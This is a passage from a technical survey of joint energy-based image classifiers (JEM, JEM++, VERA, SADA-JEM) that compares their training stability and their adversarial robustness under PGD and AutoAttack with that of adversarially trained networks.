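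Using 40 steps from the start doesn't solve the problem either. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, trained JEM four times this way, twice with ordinary Langevin sampling and twice with a sampler that left the noise out of every second step. All four runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, short of the original 150. The learning rate had already dropped to its lowest scheduled value.

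The collapse was sudden. Knopov has figures from the epoch in which it happened for two of the runs. The average energy of the generated images jumped from about −0.3 to 37 in one run and 38 in the other, while that of real images rose only to about 1 or less. The largest gradient norm in an epoch had stayed below 32 since the second epoch, but reached 75,000 and 84,000 in these runs. This is what one would expect from a bad image in the buffer, but Knopov didn't record individual batches, so couldn't identify one.

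Yang and Ji found that JEM's released code, with 20 sampling steps, regularly diverged before epoch 60. Longer chains therefore seem to delay divergence rather than prevent it, and the original recipe is still unstable in 2026. Knopov's runs used none of the changes described below, so they don't show whether those changes would have stabilized them.

Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-based Models and Their Practical Applications*, also suspect that the unbounded loss makes training unstable. They point out that a softmax output always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an unnormalised density can become arbitrarily large. They rebalanced the contributions of real and generated images so that poor samples no longer destabilised training. Their version didn't diverge, and it classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 more accurately than JEM. They also used it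 to train a joint model on speech, which they had been unable to do with the original method.

### JEM++

Yang and Ji noticed that when training diverged, the sampler was producing images with extreme pixel values. JEM++ therefore limits how far each sampling step can move the image, by clamping every entry of the energy gradient to between −ε and ε:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{clamp}\bigl(\nabla_x E(x_t),\,\varepsilon\bigr)+\text{noise}$$

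Apart from the noise, one step with their settings (ε = 1 and α = 0.2) can change a pixel value by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Another change saves computation. Most of the cost of a Langevin step comes from passing the image through the whole network and the gradient back again. Write f₀(x) for the output of the first layer. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x E(x)=\Bigl(\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x}\Bigr)^{\!\top}p,\qquad p=\frac{\partial E}{\partial f_0}$$

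and only p requires the full network. Yang and Ji adapted a method called YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), which other researchers had developed to speed up adversarial training. It computes p once, holds it fixed, and updates the image N times using only the first layer. With M full passes, the chain has M × N updates. Their default of M = 10 and N = 5 gives 50 updates for the price of about ten.

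However, these 50 updates may be less effective than 50 ordinary steps. If the first layer is a plain convolution, as it usually is in wide residual networks, its derivative is the same for every image. With p fixed, the five updates between full passes are then identical, so together they equal one step five times as long.

JEM++ also changes where chains begin. JEM restarts one chain in twenty from uniform noise, whereas JEM++ restarts it from a random draw from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of one class's training images. The mean image is a coloured blur, but it is much closer to a photograph than noise is.

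The new starting points made batch normalisation usable. Batch normalisation relies on averages over the current batch, which are misleading if the batch mixes photographs with images close to noise. When Yang and Ji added it to JEM with noise starts, the network neither classified well nor generated realistic images. The Gaussian starts fixed both problems and let them switch to a simpler optimiser with a much higher learning rate.

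| Model | Full passes per update | Minutes per epoch | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEM | 20 | 30.1 | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| JEM++, M = 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 91.1% | 37.9 |
| JEM++, M = 10 | 10 | 20.1 | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++, M = 20 | 20 | 32.5 | 94.1% | 38.0 |

With 20 passes, JEM++ is slightly slower than JEM, so the speed-up comes from needing fewer passes. The extra updates between passes add very little time; at M = 5, raising N from 5 to 20 added half a minute to each epoch. The small differences in FID mean little, since Yang and Ji warn that they and JEM's developers measured image quality differently.

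They also removed components one at a time at M = 10. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.9% without the clamp, to 92.5% with JEM's optimiser, and to 91.1% without batch normalisation. When they also went back to noise starts, accuracy was 88.6% and the run diverged at epoch 28. Most of the gain therefore came from the new starting points and the batch normalisation those starting points allowed.

Five passes may not be enough for stable training. Yang and Ji called JEM++ highly stable even at M = 5, but a year later, in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, they and a colleague listed the same setting among those that regularly diverged.

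### VERA

VERA dispenses with Langevin chains during training and uses a second network, a generator, to produce the samples. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, start from an identity for the intractable constant Z. For any distribution q over images,

$$\log Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-E(x)]+H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when its samples are more varied. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals the model's own distribution p. The first two terms therefore add up to at most log Z, and they reach it when q = p. Training the generator to increase their sum pushes it towards images that have low energy but also differ from one another. One pass through the generator then replaces the 20 Langevin steps.

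The entropy term is the difficult part because the density of the generator's output is intractable. An earlier method estimated the entropy's gradient with a Markov chain that required 28 sequential gradient computations per update. VERA instead uses a weighted average over 20 samples, which can be processed in parallel.

VERA still takes JEM's other shortcut, which is to concentrate the samples where the energy is lowest. If the entropy has too much weight, the generator may produce only noise, so the joint models used a weight of 0.0001 instead of 1. This has the same effect as dividing the energy by 0.0001. JEM's faint Langevin noise amounts to dividing it by 0.00005. There is therefore no more reason to treat VERA's energy as a true log-probability than JEM's.

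VERA's training never diverged, and it was 2.8 times as fast as training with JEM's released code. With that code, 200 epochs had required several restarts and four times as many Langevin steps. VERA was also stable without the random noise that JEM adds to its training images.

In VERA, the choice of a weight α for the cross-entropy involves a trade-off between accuracy and sample quality. With α = 100, VERA reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 30.5. With α = 1, the FID improved to 27.5 but accuracy fell to 76.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.2% with the larger weight and 48.7% with the smaller.

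Part of the reason may be the cancellation that occurs in JEM's loss. With the weight included, the loss is

$$\alpha\bigl[E(x,y)-E(x)\bigr]+E(x)-E(\hat x)=\alpha E(x,y)-(\alpha-1)E(x)-E(\hat x)$$

At α = 1 the E(x) term cancels, as in JEM. At α = 100 the term −99E(x) directly lowers the wrong logits on real images. But JEM reached 92.9% with α = 1, so the cancellation can't be the whole explanation. VERA also penalises the slope of the energy around real images, and this penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy is a hundred times larger at α = 1 than at α = 100.

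That penalty flattens the marginal energy with respect to the pixels, which is close to what the flat-energy account of robustness requires. VERA would therefore be a useful test case, but Grathwohl and colleagues report no adversarial attacks on it, so its robustness is unknown.

### SADA-JEM

SADA-JEM, introduced in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, builds on JEM++. The researchers suspected that joint models classify less accurately than standard ones because training ends in a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights changes the energies drastically. They therefore trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

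$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Each SAM update first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Suppose the loss has two equally deep minima, one with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1. With ρ = 0.2, the setting used for SADA-JEM, moving that distance from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2 in the first case but only 0.02 in the second, so SAM favours the flatter one. The extra gradient takes little computation compared with the Langevin steps.

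SADA-JEM's other change is to use the original photographs for the likelihood term and augmented copies only for the cross-entropy. Image classifiers usually train on such copies, which are randomly flipped, padded and cropped. JEM used them for both terms, so it learned to generate images with the same padding and cropping. SADA-JEM also sets the Langevin noise to zero, so its chains are plain gradient descent.

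| Model, K or M = 10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEM | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| JEM with SAM | 90.1% | 35.0 |
| JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ with SAM | 94.1% | 36.6 |
| JEM++ with original photographs for the likelihood | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| SADA-JEM (both changes) | 96.0% | 11.4 |

Using the original photographs explains nearly all of the improvement in FID. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute. On JEM++, SAM alone adds 0.6 points and the original photographs alone add 0.1, but together they add 2.5. The two changes may reinforce each other, but some of the 2.5 points may come from a different learning-rate schedule. The researchers credit that schedule with much better accuracy, and only SADA-JEM was stable enough to use it.

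More Langevin steps per update improved classification slightly but made the images worse. Accuracy was 95.5% with K = 5, 96.0% with K = 10 and 96.1% with K = 20, while FID rose from 9.41 to 11.4 and then 13.1. Training was very stable even with K = 20. The gap to a standard classifier, which reached 96.2%, had almost closed, but that classifier reached 97.2% when it, like SADA-JEM, used SAM. On CIFAR-100, SADA-JEM's best accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 81.3% for a standard classifier and 83.4% for one with SAM.

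### No matching gain in robustness

None of this progress clearly improved robustness. In Yang and Ji's PGD tests, JEM++ was about as robust as JEM and less robust than adversarial training (AT), even though it classified more accurately than JEM and used a different normalisation, optimiser and sampler.

*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* claims in its published abstract that SADA-JEM outperforms JEM "by a notable margin" in several respects, including adversarial robustness. But its robustness section describes the two as similar under both L-infinity and L2 attacks, and both as more robust than a standard classifier. It also reports that SADA-JEM was more robust than JEM when K, the chain length, was small, and that a larger K significantly reduced its robustness. The abstract's robustness claim therefore applies, at best, to the versions with short chains.

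The paper shows these results only as curves, so readers can't check the size of the margin. It would have to be very large to matter at 8/255, where JEM's plain classifier keeps about 6% accuracy. A model twice as robust would still be far below the 46% of Mądry's network. *Your Classifier Can Do More*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, later called the robustness of joint energy-based models "far inferior to adversarial training". Xiulong Yang, the first author of both the JEM++ and SADA-JEM papers, co-wrote it.

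It is also unclear whether the SADA-JEM curves describe the plain classifier or one that refines its inputs. The researchers say they used the EOT and BPDA attacks that Hill and colleagues had applied to energy-based defences. Without refinement, both attacks reduce to ordinary PGD, so choosing them suggests that the test included refinement. But neither *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* nor its supplement gives the number of refinement steps or averaged runs. If refinement used zero noise, as training did, every run would produce the same image and averaging them would have no effect.

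Either way, the curves are weak evidence of robustness at 8/255, because PGD overstated the accuracy of JEM's plain classifier in 2019, and of its refined version even more. AutoAttack results for such joint models came later.

### Do longer chains make the energy steeper?

The SADA-JEM paper uses the flat-energy account of Zhu and colleagues to explain why robustness falls as K rises. In that account, longer chains end closer to real photographs, which makes the energy steeper there. The samples should then resemble real images more closely as K rises, but their FID worsens from 9.41 to 13.1. This doesn't refute the explanation, because FID compares whole collections of images and doesn't measure how far each sample is from the nearest photograph. However, the paper doesn't report that distance, so it offers no direct evidence that longer chains end closer to photographs.

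Its results on unfamiliar images fit the explanation better. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers using log p(x) rose from 0.91 with K = 5 to 0.95 with K = 10 and 0.98 with K = 20. With photographs of faces in place of the house numbers, it rose from 0.82 to 0.88 and 0.95. Longer chains evidently widened the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

However, an image of a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph by much more than 8/255 per pixel, so this difference is little evidence about the slope right next to the photograph. The attack also increases the classification loss, not the marginal energy, and the slope of that loss can stay small even if the marginal and joint energies both become steeper.

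Long chains don't always go with low robustness. IGEBM was trained with three times as many steps per update as JEM and was still far more robust at 8/255, though the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Another possible explanation is that SADA-JEM behaves more like a standard classifier as K rises, since its accuracy approaches the standard 96.2%. The gradient of the classification loss at the test images for each K would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

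Such a test would also need several training runs for each K. Knopov's two Langevin runs differed only in their random seed and reached similar accuracy, 92.9% and 92.5%, but their energies differed in how well they separated photographs from house numbers. In one run, the AUROC for this task rose from 0.42 at epoch 85 to 0.57 at epoch 105, then fell to 0.50 at epoch 115. In the other, it rose steadily to 0.61 over the last 20 epochs. If robustness varies in the same way, the result of comparing single runs could depend on the seed and on when training stopped.

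### Smooth in the weights, steep in the pixels

The researchers tested SADA-JEM's robustness because they thought its smoother energy landscape might help. That landscape is the energy of the training images as a function of the model's weights, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels.

Their supplement plots this landscape for each model as the weights move in two directions. The vertical axes cover these approximate ranges:

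| Model | Range of energies in the plot |
| --- | --- |
| Standard classifier | 3.5 |
| JEM | 200 |
| JEM with SAM | 17.5 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 5 | 1.75 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 10 | 3.5 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 20 | 1.4 |

These ranges are only a rough measure of sharpness, and they show no consistent relationship with robustness. JEM's landscape is more than fifty times as steep as the standard classifier's, yet JEM is more robust. SADA-JEM's landscape is flatter than JEM's by a similar factor or more, but the paper calls their robustness similar. SADA-JEM with K = 20 has the flattest landscape, but it was less robust than SADA-JEM with K = 5.

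There is a connection between the two kinds of smoothness in principle. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image by a weight matrix W. Changing the image by δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. Changing the weights by

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

has exactly the same effect on that image, because ΔW x = Wδ. An attack on one image is therefore equivalent to a particular change in the weights, and a network that tolerates every such change would withstand the attack.

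But the equivalent change is different for each image, and SAM looks for one change that raises the average loss over a whole batch. In general,

$$\max_{\epsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\theta+\epsilon)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\epsilon}L_i(\theta+\epsilon)$$

and the gap can be large. Suppose a certain weight change raises the loss on one image by 1 and lowers it on another by 1, while the opposite change does the reverse. The average loss is flat in this direction, so SAM finds nothing to correct. An attacker perturbs each image separately and can raise both losses by 1. Adversarial training does search around each image separately, which SAM does not.

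## 2023–2024: what attacks do to a classifier's energy

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed refinement on the assumption that attacked images are unlikely under the model, but did not report the energy of such images. Later researchers measured it in ordinary classifiers and found that the most common attack produces images that are more likely under the model than the originals.

### Attacked images with lower energy than real ones

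Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, attacked standard classifiers with untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong class. They then compared the marginal energy E(x) of clean and attacked images. On Imagenette, a small dataset whose images are larger than CIFAR-10's, they ran 40 steps at 8/255. The attacked images had much lower energy than the clean ones, and the two energy distributions barely overlapped. More attack steps lowered the average energy further.

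The only architecture they name is ResNet10, a small image classifier. In 2024, Mirza and colleagues found the same trend in three deeper networks and in a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture JEM uses. The energy of CIFAR-10 images fell less in the deeper networks, but on CIFAR-100 all three ended near −50. All these networks had ordinary classifier training rather than JEM's, so the finding may not carry over to JEM.

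"More likely" here refers only to the density that the logits define. Mirza and colleagues stress that attacked images still lie outside the distribution of real images. Grathwohl and colleagues may therefore be right that attacked images are unlike anything in the training data, even though the model assigns them a high density.

### Why other papers call the same images high-energy

Zhu and colleagues, and later Jiang and colleagues in a paper on joint models, describe adversarial examples as high-energy points. Both papers plot the joint energy E(x,y), so they don't contradict the results of Beadini and Masi, who measured the marginal energy E(x). PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, E(x,y) − E(x), so it can succeed by raising the joint energy, lowering the marginal energy, or both.

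The three-class network from earlier shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Class 1 is correct, and the clean image has logits (4, 1, 0). Suppose a strong attack changes them to (3, 8, 0). The table also includes two weaker attacks.

| Logits | Predicted class | E(x) | E(x,1) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 1, 0), clean | 1 | −4.07 | −4 | 0.07 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 1 | −3.35 | −3 | 0.35 |
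| (2, 3, 0) | 2 | −3.35 | −2 | 1.35 |
| (3, 8, 0) | 2 | −8.01 | −3 | 5.01 |

Under the strong attack, E(x,1) rises from −4 to −3, while E(x) falls from −4.07 to −8.01. The loss grows by 4.94, and the fall in marginal energy accounts for 3.94 of that. The model assigns the attacked image about 51 times the density of the original, yet misclassifies it with great confidence.

This happens because the joint energy depends on the correct class's logit, while the marginal energy E(x) depends mostly on the largest logit, whatever its class. While the correct logit is still the largest, lowering it tends to raise E(x), as in the second row. Once a wrong class has the largest logit, raising that logit lowers E(x). The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so PGD can keep increasing it by raising the wrong logit long after the prediction has changed. That would explain why longer attacks reach lower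 energies.

### Attacks that leave the energy alone or raise it

Mirza and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks on the WideResNet, which classified 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Most attacks used the 8/255 limit. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change that raises a wrong logit above the correct one, used an L2 limit instead.

| Attack | Marginal energy E(x) | Joint energy E(x,y) |
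| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | much lower | much higher |
| KL attack used in TRADES | lower | higher for some images, lower for others |
| APGD, AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD | lower for nearly all images | higher |
| Targeted APGD | higher | higher |
| FAB | shifted as in targeted attacks | overlaps with clean images |
| Square Attack and CW | overlaps with clean images | overlaps with clean images |

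They explain the targeted result by a change of sign. A cross-entropy attack targeting class t minimises E(x,t) − E(x), so it can lower its loss by raising the marginal energy E(x). Attacks such as CW optimise the margin between logits, and their loss has no term that lowers E(x).

The KL attack maximises the difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. PGD reduced accuracy to zero, but the KL attack left roughly a third of the images correctly classified and raised the correct logit for some. This can happen because greater confidence in the correct class also changes the prediction. With two classes, moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9999, 0.0001) gives a KL divergence of about 0.60, more than the 0.37 for moving to (0.5, 0.5).

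Low marginal energy makes PGD images easy to detect unless the attacker tries to hide it. With a threshold on E(x), Beadini and Masi detected 98.38% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.62% of clean ones. They then added 1.2 × E(x) to the loss that PGD maximises, which changes the objective from E(x,y) − E(x) to E(x,y) + 0.2E(x). This "High-Energy PGD" still reduced accuracy to zero, and its images had similar energies to clean ones. They give no detection rate for it, but the two energy distributions largely overlap, so a threshold can't reliably separate them.

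### When refinement could fail

None of these papers tested refinement, so what follows is inference. Small, noiseless steps down the marginal energy can never increase it. If an attack has lowered an image's energy from −4.07 to −8.01, such steps can't return it to the original image. They could still reach the correct class by finding a region of even lower energy there, but the starting point is unpromising. At logits (3, 8, 0), the wrong class has a probability of 0.993, so nearly all of the first step goes into raising its logit further. JEM's steps are large and slightly noisy, so they might leave this low-energy region, but nothing directs them back to the correct class.

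Refinement has a better chance against a weak attack. At (3, 2, 0), the energy is higher than at the clean image and the correct logit is still the largest, so lowering the energy probably restores the original confidence, though the classifier already labels that image correctly. Refinement would matter more for images just past the decision boundary, such as (2, 3, 0), where the energy is also higher than at the clean image. Even there, the wrong class supplies 71% of the weight in the first step, so high energy alone doesn't guarantee a return to the right class.

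This may help explain why refinement did much better in the 2019 transfer test than against later, stronger attacks, but the images' distance from the boundary alone could explain the difference.

Joint training might change this. An ordinary classifier's loss depends only on differences between logits, so nothing in its training stops E(x) from becoming very low near a photograph. JEM's training raises the energy wherever its Langevin chains end. If the chains often reached regions like those PGD finds, training would raise the energy there, and attacked images might have higher energy than real ones, as Grathwohl and colleagues assumed. However, JEM's chains don't start from photographs and may rarely come within 8/255 of a particular one.

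When Hill and colleagues re-tested JEM, ten refinement steps raised its robust accuracy by only about three points. A small gain would be expected if the attacked images already had low energy, but ten steps may also have been too few. Their own defence, which refines images with a separate energy-based model, did far better against an attack that ignored refinement. With separate networks, an attack that lowers the classifier's marginal energy doesn't necessarily lower the energy used for refinement. This could be an advantage, but the two defences also differ in chain length and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

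Measuring E(x) on JEM's released network before and after PGD would show directly how the attack changes it. The closest published figures come from Jiang and colleagues, who found an average energy difference between clean and attacked images of 5.93 for JEM and 10.18 for a standard classifier. They plot the joint energy, so these figures suggest that joint training limits how far PGD raises E(x,y), but they don't show whether E(x) rises or falls.

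### Robust classifiers and smoother energy

Mirza and colleagues also compared eight adversarially trained networks whose published robust accuracies ranged from 49.25% to 70.69%. For each test image, they measured how an attack changed both energies. The changes were closer to zero and varied less between images in the more robust networks. They conclude that better adversarial training (AT) produces a smoother energy, even though none of the AT methods they compared was designed to do so.

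Part of this link follows from the definition of the loss as E(x,y) − E(x). An attack that changes neither energy by much can't change the loss by much. But a smooth marginal energy is not enough to make a classifier robust. An attack that changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 0) leaves E(x) unchanged at −4.07 but changes the prediction to class 2. The eight networks also differ in training data and method, and the two most robust ones used large numbers of generated images, so the comparison can't show that smoothing the energy would make a given network more robust.

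The direction of the change also depends on the network. Early in ordinary AT with PGD, clean and attacked training images have similar marginal energies. Late in training, E(x) − E(x′), where x′ is the attacked image, falls steeply below zero, so the attacked images have higher energy. PGD has the opposite effect on a standard classifier. A likely reason is that attacks on a robust network's training images mostly fail, so the correct logit stays the largest and lowering it raises the energy, as when the logits go from (4, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0).

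A result in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. Networks trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. When this happened, E(x) − E(x′) rose sharply, so the energy of attacked images fell relative to that of clean ones, as it does in a standard classifier.

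### PGD training and TRADES

The late fall in E(x) − E(x′) under PGD training coincides with robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images gets worse as training continues. With TRADES, the difference stayed almost constant and the test error on attacked images did not rise in the same way. Mirza and colleagues look for the cause in the TRADES loss, which adds a KL penalty, weighted by β, to the cross-entropy on the clean image. Written in energies, the penalty is

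$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\bigl[E(x',k)-E(x,k)\bigr]+E(x)-E(x')$$

Mirza and colleagues argue that TRADES reduces overfitting by aligning the energies of clean and attacked images. Their measurements agree with this, but the TRADES penalty doesn't require the energies to align, because it controls only the differences between an image's logits. If the clean image has logits (4, 1, 0) and the attacked one has (14, 11, 10), the predicted probabilities are the same and the penalty is zero, although the marginal energies differ by 10. The observed alignment must therefore arise in some less direct way.

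They also show that TRADES becomes PGD training if β is 1 and the network is almost certain of the correct class on clean images. The loss then reduces to E(x′,y) − E(x′), the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. For any other β, the same algebra gives β times that cross-entropy, because the loss on the clean image is nearly zero. TRADES may therefore resist overfitting because its predictions on clean images stay less certain, rather than because of the size of β.

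### Weighting training images by energy

Mirza and colleagues used these observations to design Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), which gives more weight to training images with high marginal energy. They had first trained networks without certain groups of CIFAR-10 images. Leaving out the 6,500 correctly classified images with the highest energies reduced robustness about as much as leaving out all 3,317 misclassified ones. Leaving out the 6,500 images with the lowest energies made less difference. They infer that energy matters more than whether the network classifies an image correctly. However, the same effect took nearly twice as many high-energy images, so each misclassified image may still matter more.

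WEAT multiplies the whole loss for each image by

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\log\bigl(1+\exp(|E(x)|)\bigr)}$$

The weight is 1.44 at zero energy and close to 1/|E(x)| once the energy is below about −3. In the experiment that left images out, the high-energy group began at −3.87, where the weight is 0.26, and the low-energy group began at −11.48, where it is 0.09. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't reduce its loss just by changing the energy. Because E(x) doesn't depend on the label, WEAT can use the weights from the start, whereas some earlier weighting schemes need a warm-up period.

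WEAT has two versions. WEAT-NAT keeps the TRADES loss, which applies cross-entropy to clean images, while WEAT-ADV applies cross-entropy to attacked images instead. Both keep the KL penalty. The figures below are averages over five training runs of a ResNet-18, a smaller network than JEM's, with attacks at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
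| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 82.43% | 49.03% | 45.37% | 20.99% |
| TRADES | 82.91% | 52.65% | 49.46% | 24.29% |
| WEAT-NAT | 83.36% | 52.43% | 49.02% | 24.88% |
| WEAT-ADV | 81.00% | 53.35% | 49.75% | 25.63% |

On CIFAR-10, WEAT-ADV is only 0.3 points more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower. The gain under AutoAttack is larger on CIFAR-100, at 1.3 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy rises from 17.24% to 18.45% in a single run.

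Only part of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from the energy weights. In that comparison, applying unweighted cross-entropy to attacked images gave 24.59%, and adding the weights raised this to 25.43%. The 2025 follow-up by Mirza and colleagues also found that part of WEAT's benefit comes from making the loss smaller overall, rather than from favouring high-energy images. For typical energies, WEAT divides the loss by between 4 and 12. The usual penalty on large network weights, if left unchanged, then has more influence relative to the loss, which could itself reduce overfitting.

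The follow-up proposes a more direct approach, the Delta Energy Regularizer, which smooths the energy around training images, and reports that it reduces both robust and catastrophic overfitting. Like WEAT, the method is a form of adversarial training and has no term that teaches the network the density of real images. The gains therefore support using energy to improve adversarial training, but they aren't evidence that joint training makes a classifier robust.

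## 2025–2026: joint models under AutoAttack, beside adversarial training

Most published figures for joint models come from PGD attacks of differing strength. In 2026 Jiang and colleagues tested four of these models with AutoAttack (AA). At 8/255, JEM kept only 4.28% accuracy, much as earlier re-tests would suggest, but JEM++ kept a surprising 41.06%. That is close to the accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained network, although JEM++ was trained without attacked images. If the figure is right, something like the 2019 claim holds for JEM++ after all.

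### The four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein designed two of them as repairs to PGD.

APGD-CE maximizes the cross-entropy loss, as PGD does, but adjusts its step size automatically. Its first steps are 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once. In a 100-iteration run, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. PGD-20 uses a fixed step size, which the tester has to guess.

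APGD-DLR moves in the same way but climbs another loss, the difference of logits ratio. Write z for the logits, y for the correct class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ for the three largest logits in descending order. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For logits (4, 1, 0) with class 1 correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −3/4. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, the DLR loss stays the same, but the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss that aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

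The other two are FAB, which minimises the size of the change, and the gradient-free Square Attack, which queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

The attacks in AutoAttack differ enough that they rarely all fail on the same network. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. Another kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic defences, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of Mądry's network fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

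### Randomised defences and refinement

AutoAttack is less dependable when the classifier is random, as it is with Langevin refinement. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein dropped FAB because its adversarial images lie too close to the decision boundary. They averaged each APGD gradient over 20 runs and had Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. AutoAttack's ready-made version for randomised classifiers contains only gradient attacks, so it has no other kind of attack to fall back on if the gradients are misleading. Running the standard version on a randomised classifier produces a warning that is easy to overlook.

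The only published AutoAttack figures for JEM with refinement are Croce and Hein's, for which they reused images made to fool JEM-0. They also tested at half the usual perturbation size:

| Model | 4/255, 2019 attack | 4/255, Croce and Hein | 8/255, 2019 attack | 8/255, Croce and Hein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEM-0 | 50.8% | 42.55% | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 67.1% | 45.49% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
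| JEM-10 | 72.6% | 47.97% | 47.6% | 9.92% |

At 4/255, ten refinement steps add about 5 points, compared with 22 in the 2019 test. But JEM-0's 42.55% is a real gain over ordinary training, since the ordinary classifier described earlier fell to 5.4% at 3/255. JEM-0's result is also roughly what one would expect if perturbations had to be 8/3 as large to reduce JEM to the same accuracy as a standard classifier.

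A full AutoAttack test of JEM-10 would have to pass gradients through ten Langevin steps. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* shows how one might do it. Its defence first takes five steps that make the image more likely under a diffusion model, moving each pixel value by at most 8/255, and then classifies the result with the same diffusion model. The researchers computed approximate gradients with BPDA, as Hill and colleagues had done, and ran AutoAttack with them. The defence's accuracy under this attack was 75.67%.

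To check the approximation, they cut the defence to a single step so that they had enough memory to compute exact gradients. Accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images out of 512. They also tried to find adversarial images to which the diffusion model already assigned high likelihood, so that the steps would not change them, but this attack did no better. Nobody seems to have run comparable tests on a joint energy-based classifier with refinement.

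### The 2026 comparison

Jiang and colleagues used standard AutoAttack "without any defense specific adjustments" and don't mention refinement. The clean accuracy they list for JEM, 92.90%, is the same as the plain classifier's, so their figures almost certainly describe the plain classifiers, without refinement.

| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard classifier | 96.10% | 0.06% | 0% |
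| JEM | 92.90% | 7.28% | 4.28% |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | – | 41.06% |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 43.64% | 29.63% |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 30.55% (Zhu and colleagues) | 28.43% |
| Nine adversarially trained networks | 82.25–87.74% | 52.56–62.38% | 50.23–55.52% |
| Three trained on generated images as well | 87.50–91.12% | – | 61.51–63.38% |

The adversarially trained (AT) networks in the last two rows have the same architecture as JEM, a WideResNet-28-10. Larger AT networks do better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. A much deeper and wider AT network, a WideResNet-94-16, was first, and a WideResNet-70-16 was fifth. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* had tested what appears to be the same WideResNet-70-16, trained on images from a diffusion model, and measured 70.90% on 512 test images.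 The first-place network should therefore be above 70%.

Robust accuracy may still have room to improve. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a study in which it rose with network size and the amount of synthetic training data, levelling off near 90%. Part of the remaining error came from attacked images that also fool people.

Under AutoAttack, even JEM++, the best of the four joint models, is 9 points behind the weakest AT network and about 30 behind the strongest ones. It does have higher clean accuracy than all twelve AT networks in the table.

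### Figures that don't fit together

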